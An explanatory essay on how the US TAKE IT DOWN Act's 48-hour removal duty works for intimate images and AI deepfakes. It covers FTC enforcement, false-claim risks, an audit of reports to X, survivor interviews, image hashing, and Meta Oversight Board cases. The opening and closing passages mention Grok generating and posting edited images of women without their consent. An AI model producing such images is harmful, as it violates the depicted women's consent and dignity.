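A woman depicted in an image knows whether she consented to it, while the people who counted Grok's images had to guess. If she finds an image of herself that she didn't consent to, she can ask the platform to remove it, and since May 2026 US law has given platforms 48 hours to act on a valid request. The platform judges whether her request is valid, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) judges whether the platform has done enough.

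### What she has to send

Suppose the accountant finds an intimate fake of herself on a social network. In the TAKE IT DOWN Act, U.S. Congress put the platform's duties in a separate part from the criminal offences. She, or someone she authorises, has to send the platform four things in writing:

1. a physical or electronic signature
2. enough information for the platform to find the picture
3. a short statement that she believes in good faith that the picture is not consensual, with any relevant information that helps the platform establish this
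4. contact details

She doesn't have to prove that the picture is fake, because the duty also covers genuine intimate images. At least with the platform, she avoids the burden of disproof that Flynn and colleagues' interviewees described. She also doesn't have to show that the picture harmed her, though a prosecutor might have to.

According to the law firm ZwillGen, perhaps the most significant unanswered question is what triggers the duty to remove an image. On one reading, the platform must comply with any request that has the four parts. On another, it may first check that the picture is intimate and that the sender is the woman in it. The second reading seems more sensible, since a moderator can look at a picture well within 48 hours. But a signature doesn't show who sent the request, and a platform that asks for a passport or a selfie demands more personal data from someone who has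 just lost control of her image.

The duty applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for what users post, and to those that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. It doesn't apply to email. ZwillGen thinks it could extend to collaboration tools, depending on how the FTC reads the Act, so it is uncertain whether the accountant could use it to get a fake removed from the office chat.

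### Copies

The platform has to remove the picture as soon as possible and within 48 hours. In the same period it must make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "any known identical copies". The Act doesn't specify which efforts count as reasonable.

In a letter to platforms before the deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote that people need not report duplicates and that the platform must find these itself. One request should therefore be enough even if other users have posted the accountant's fake 30 times. But a cropped version may not count as identical, and a second fake made from the same holiday photograph certainly doesn't. The Act also doesn't expressly require the platform to stop someone from posting the picture again the following week. Ferguson only asked companies to consider technology that would prevent this.

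### Enforcement since May 2026

A platform that doesn't reasonably comply faces civil penalties of $53,088 per violation. The FTC began enforcement on 19 May 2026 and opened a complaints site the same day. According to NCOSE's *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, a campaign group's summary, Ferguson had sent his letter to X, Meta, Alphabet, TikTok, Reddit and about ten other companies.

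Someone whose removal request has failed can report it to the FTC, which accepts up to five images at a time if they are on the same platform. She can also report a platform that has no working request process. A report doesn't take the image down, since only the platform can do that. The FTC uses complaints to decide which companies to investigate, and the Act gives her no express right to sue the platform herself.

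The FTC also sent warnings to 12 companies that sell "nudify" tools. Its announcement said they appeared to be breaking the law because they had no process for requesting removal. The Act is an awkward fit for these tools because the removal duty concerns pictures "published on" a platform, and a nudify app may show its picture only to the user who ordered it. The warnings make more sense for apps that also display users' results in a gallery. In either case, a removal form helps a woman only after the app has created a nude image of her.

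Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) reported that by the deadline all the major platforms had set up ways to request removal, but that advocates expected to need the courts to ensure strong implementation. A request form alone is weak evidence of compliance. A review by Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab (2026) found that reporting systems were onerous and unclear, and that most platforms kept reported pictures visible instead of removing them as a precaution. In late September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was still explaining what to do when a platform had not responded within 48 hours.

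Early evidence of the Act's effect on the supply of fakes predates the removal duty. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three forums around the time in 2025 when the bill's passage became nearly certain and MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, shut down. They used other pornographic sections of each forum to estimate how busy the deepfake section would have been without these events. On all three forums, users shared and requested more fakes than estimated. Some of the increase may have come from former MrDeepfakes users, and the study can't separate the closure's effect from the law's. The results do suggest that the threat of prosecution didn't drive the forums' users away.

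### False claims

Critics of the Act expect platforms to remove too much. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy & Technology told CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, that the fines encourage platforms to take down whatever people complain about. The threshold formula for safety filters, which compares the costs of the two possible mistakes, shows why. Suppose that a lawful picture is worth $5 to the platform and that refusing a valid removal request costs it $53,088. The platform will then remove the picture if there is at least one chance in about 10,600 that the request is valid. If the FTC penalises only one wrongful refusal in 100, the expected cost falls to about $531, and the platform will still remove the picture if the chance is at least one in about 107.

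A platform risks little by wrongly removing a picture, because the Act protects it from claims over material that it removes in good faith if unlawful publication appeared evident from the circumstances. This protection applies even if the picture turns out to be lawful. The person who posted the picture loses most, and the Act gives that person no right to reply.

A stalker or rival could file a false claim against an adult performer's work by pretending to be her. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law*, published by Tech Policy Press, warns that such requests could suppress lawful and consensual sexual expression. A politician could also send an honest request that harms public debate. The criminal offence excludes pictures of public concern, such as a genuine photograph of a mayor exposing himself in his office, but the removal duty has no such exclusion. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*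 (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the removal system may reach a broader range of content than the criminal provisions, and expresses distrust of the agency enforcing it. Donald Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he planned to use the law himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online than he was.

Supporters reply that delay does more damage. *A Research-Based Approach to Protecting Intimate Images* (Facebook, 2019), which drew on interviews with victims, concluded that the damage grows the longer an image stays online. Survivors' groups such as RAINN, in *One Year After the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), welcomed the complaints site as a way to hold companies to account. A wrongful removal is also easier to undo than a delay. A platform can restore a performer's picture a few days later, but it can't retrieve a fake from the phones of the accountant's colleagues.

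This is a good argument for hiding a picture first and investigating afterwards, but only if somebody does investigate. Under American copyright law, a user whose post has been removed can send a counter-notice, and the platform generally restores the post within 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues. People who knowingly make false claims can be liable for damages. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has neither safeguard, although it doesn't stop platforms from hearing the other side. An appeal would work well for the performer, but less well for a newspaper whose photograph of the mayor matters most in the week before an election. Platforms should send requests about news photographs to a specialist within the 48 hours instead of removing the photographs automatically.

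It is hard to tell how common false claims are without figures from the platforms. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* therefore asks companies to cover the Act in their transparency reports. The most useful figures would be the number of requests, the share refused and the share of removals reversed on appeal. A high refusal rate could mean that many claims were false or the platform was ignoring victims, so someone independent would also have to check a sample.

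### Fifty reports to X

Before the Act, a woman's chances of getting an intimate image removed depended on which form she filled in. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) posted 50 AI-generated nudes on X from their own accounts. They reported 25 as non-consensual nudity, which X's rules already banned, and 25 as copyright infringement.

| Reported as | Reports | Removed | Time |
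|---|---:|---:|---|
| Copyright infringement | 25 | 25 | Within 25 hours |
| Non-consensual nudity | 25 | 0 | Still up after three weeks |

The Berkman Klein Center's *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024) gives the same counts. With only 25 nudity reports, even a true removal rate of about 11% would produce no removals one time in 20. But chance can't plausibly explain a difference of 25 to 0.

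The researchers used invented women to avoid exposing real victims, but this limits what the test can establish. X allows consensual adult nudity, and its moderators may have found no sign that these pictures wronged anyone. A report from a real woman, with her name and an ordinary photograph of her face, might have succeeded. However, the copyright claims were not obviously stronger, because American copyright protects only human authorship and a picture made wholly by software may have no copyright. X removed all 25 anyway, presumably because copyright law made it risky to leave them up. Both sides of the argument about the Act can therefore cite the audit, since legal pressure gets pictures removed quickly but may do so even when the claim is doubtful.

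Copyright has never been a good substitute for a rule about consent, because the photographer usually owns it. A woman can use it to have a selfie removed, but not a picture that her former husband took. Her rights in a fake made from someone else's photograph are even weaker. A copyright claim can also reveal her name to the person who posted the picture.

X still forbids non-consensual nudity, including fakes that put someone's face on a nude body. It now also has to remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request or risk a penalty. Researchers can't test this by repeating the audit, because an invented woman is not an "identifiable individual" and nobody could honestly sign a request for her. They would need volunteers willing to post, and then report, intimate pictures of themselves.

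Li Qiwei, who led the audit, sees legal pressure as the part of the Act that could work. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *What Does It Take to Get Non-Consensual Nudity Removed Online*, Li also warns of collateral removals and points out that survivors still have to find, document and report the pictures, then start again when they reappear.

### What reporting is like

For *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (2025), Li, Kennon and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier audit, interviewed 13 adults in the United States about their experience of reporting intimate images of themselves. The interviews took place between April and August 2025, before platforms had to comply with the removal duty. Many of the incidents had happened when the participants were teenagers.

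Participants wanted platforms to remove the pictures and to stop the people responsible from doing more. To report a picture, they had to look at it again and then fit what had happened into a menu of narrow categories, which worked badly when one person had posted pictures, sent threats and published an address. Platforms often replied that nothing was wrong or didn't reply at all, and some took action against the person who had complained. Many participants eventually left services they had relied on for friendship and support.

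Li and colleagues call this institutional betrayal, a term psychologists use when an institution's response to a trauma makes it worse, as when a university dismisses a student's report of rape. The term is useful because it separates the harm done by the person who posted the picture from the harm done by the complaints process, which a company can fix. A study of thirteen volunteers can't show how often reporting goes this badly, and people with bad experiences may have been keener to take part. The police don't seem to be much better. The study cites a survey in which fewer than 30% of adults who had reported such images to the police found it helpful.

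The Act addresses some of these complaints. It requires platforms to decide within two days, and the FTC recommends that they provide confirmation numbers and status updates. But people still have to find the picture themselves, and platforms don't have to suspend whoever posted it.

### Image fingerprints

A depicted person can sometimes act before anyone posts the picture. Facebook's early tool let people who feared a leak send it the photograph so that it could block copies, but this meant trusting the company with a picture they wanted nobody to see. Two newer services don't require people to hand over the picture. StopNCII, run by the British charity SWGfL, is for adults. Take It Down, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), is for pictures taken when the person was under 18, even if they are now an adult. The service is unrelated to the Act of the same name.

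Both services turn the picture into a fingerprint, or hash, on the user's phone or computer. Only the hash leaves the device. The service passes it to participating companies, which hash the pictures on their own platforms and look for a match.

One type of hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. For photographs, StopNCII uses PDQ, a type developed by Meta that tolerates small changes. PDQ shrinks the picture, describes its broad pattern of light and dark with 256 numbers, and records each number as 1 if it is above the median and 0 if it isn't. Software then counts the positions at which two hashes differ. For example, 10110010 and 10110110 differ at one position out of eight.

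The PDQ hashes of two unrelated pictures should differ at about 128 of their 256 positions, as two series of coin tosses would, while those of a picture and its resized copy differ at only a few. PDQ's developers suggest treating 31 or fewer differences as a match. If the positions behaved like coin tosses, the standard deviation would be 8, and an accidental match would be about 12 standard deviations below the average. Real pictures are less random, but false matches are still far rarer than in a search for a face.

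If a man posts one fake of the accountant on 40 sites, one hash can block it on every participating site. If he generates 40 different fakes, she needs 40 hashes, because a hash describes the pattern of light and dark in a picture and doesn't identify the person shown. She also needs a copy of each picture to make its hash, so she can't block a fake that someone has only threatened to make.

A company could instead search for a victim's face, which would also find new pictures of her. But it would need a database of victims' faces and a way to work out which pictures were intimate. It would also have the false matches and privacy problems of any face search. The search might still be worthwhile for someone who has a persistent abuser and asks for it, since the company would be looking only for her.

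Hashes can also spread a false claim. StopNCII never sees the picture, so it can't tell whether it is intimate or whether the person who submitted it is the person shown. Participating companies therefore need to look at a matching picture before they remove it. Ferguson's letter suggests that platforms send the hashes of pictures they have removed to StopNCII or NCMEC. One successful request could then protect the accountant on other sites, but a mistaken removal would also spread to any platform that didn't check the picture itself.

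### Two famous women and Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has an appeal body, the Oversight Board, whose members come from outside the company. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its recommendations about policy don't. In *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures*, published in July 2024, the Board compared how Meta had handled two AI-generated nudes.

The first picture, on Instagram, resembled a public figure from India. A user reported it as pornography. Nobody at Meta reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it automatically and the picture stayed up. The user appealed, and the system closed the appeal in the same way. Meta removed the picture only after the user appealed to the Board and the Board took the case.

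The second, in a Facebook group for AI art, showed a man groping a nude woman who resembled an American public figure named in the caption. Another user had posted the same picture earlier. Meta's specialists had removed that copy under a rule against "derogatory sexualized photoshop or drawings" and added it to a bank of hashes, so Meta's software removed the new copy automatically. The person who posted it appealed and lost.

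The Board asked why the picture of the Indian woman wasn't in the bank too. Meta said it had relied on press reports about the American picture and had seen none about the Indian one. It then added the Indian picture to the bank and disabled the account that had posted it.

Press coverage is a reasonable sign that a picture is a non-consensual fake, because a journalist has usually checked whom it shows. But relying on coverage favours people whom journalists write about, and in this case it led to different treatment even between two famous women. The Board was more worried about people who are not famous. They get no press coverage, so they must either accept that the pictures will spread or find and report each one themselves.

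The Board agreed that both pictures had to be removed. It thought a label would not have been enough, because sharing and viewing such pictures harms the people depicted even when viewers know they are fake. It also recommended that Meta move the rule from its policy on bullying to its policy on sexual exploitation, replace "derogatory" with "non-consensual", and find a broader term than "photoshop". Moderators would then decide whether the person consented, which is the right test because a flattering nude of the accountant isn't derogatory, but she still didn't agree to it. The Board further suggested that Meta treat AI generation of an intimate picture as a sign that the person didn't consent. This will sometimes be wrong, as when a couple make such pictures together, but few people publish fake nudes of themselves.

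Meta's system closed the complaint after 48 hours without a response, whereas under the Act a platform that does not respond within 48 hours of a valid request can be fined. However, the Act wouldn't necessarily have helped in the Indian case, because a user had made the report and the Act requires a request from the woman depicted or someone acting for her.

In June 2025 the Board decided a case about a non-sexual likeness. A Facebook video promoting an online game used a crude imitation of the Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário and drew more than 600,000 views. Meta had left it up after a user reported it. The Board overruled Meta and criticised it for letting only specialist teams enforce its rule against impersonating famous people to deceive others. Ordinary reviewers saw most of the reports but could not apply the rule. The Board wanted Meta to give these reviewers signs to look for,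 which would help with well-known faces but not with a scam that used the accountant's face to fool her clients.

### Who can complain

Under the Act, the 48-hour deadline for removal starts only when the identifiable person or someone she authorises sends a request. A lawyer, a charity or a sister may be best placed to send it, because an agent can spare her from looking at the picture again. The Act doesn't specify how an agent proves that she gave permission, and a controlling former partner might claim to have it.

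Parents are presumably authorised to act for a young child, and the FTC accepts complaints from people whose child appears in a picture. Who reports matters less for a sexual image of a child, because anyone can report one. Mai and colleagues also note that American platforms must report such material to NCMEC once they know of it.

A face swap may wrong two women, but the Act probably helps only one of them. The woman whose face appears can request removal, whereas the woman whose body appears can do so only if the picture also shows a distinguishing characteristic of hers, such as a birthmark.

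The dead have an even weaker position. The removal request must state that the identifiable individual has a good-faith belief, which a dead woman can't have, so a platform could reject a request from her family. OpenAI lets estates object to ordinary depictions, but that is company policy and applies only to its own products.

Friends and strangers can still use a platform's ordinary report button. Facebook said in 2019 that anyone could report a non-consensual intimate image, while X has required the depicted person to report some kinds herself. One reason for X's approach is that a stranger can't know whether a couple agreed to post a picture. In Britain, the Online Safety Act requires services to take reasonable steps to remove illegal content once they are aware of it, and a friend's report can make them aware.

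Complaints, removal and appeal all depend on someone finding the picture. When Grok posted an edited photograph in the same thread as the original, the woman who had posted the original had a good chance of seeing it. She would have almost no chance of seeing a fake shared in a private group chat, and no chance of seeing one that stayed on its maker's phone. A service could notify her only if it could identify her. Meta could have notified people when users depicted them with Muse Image, because users had to tag an account, but an app that receives a photograph of an unnamed woman cannot notify her.
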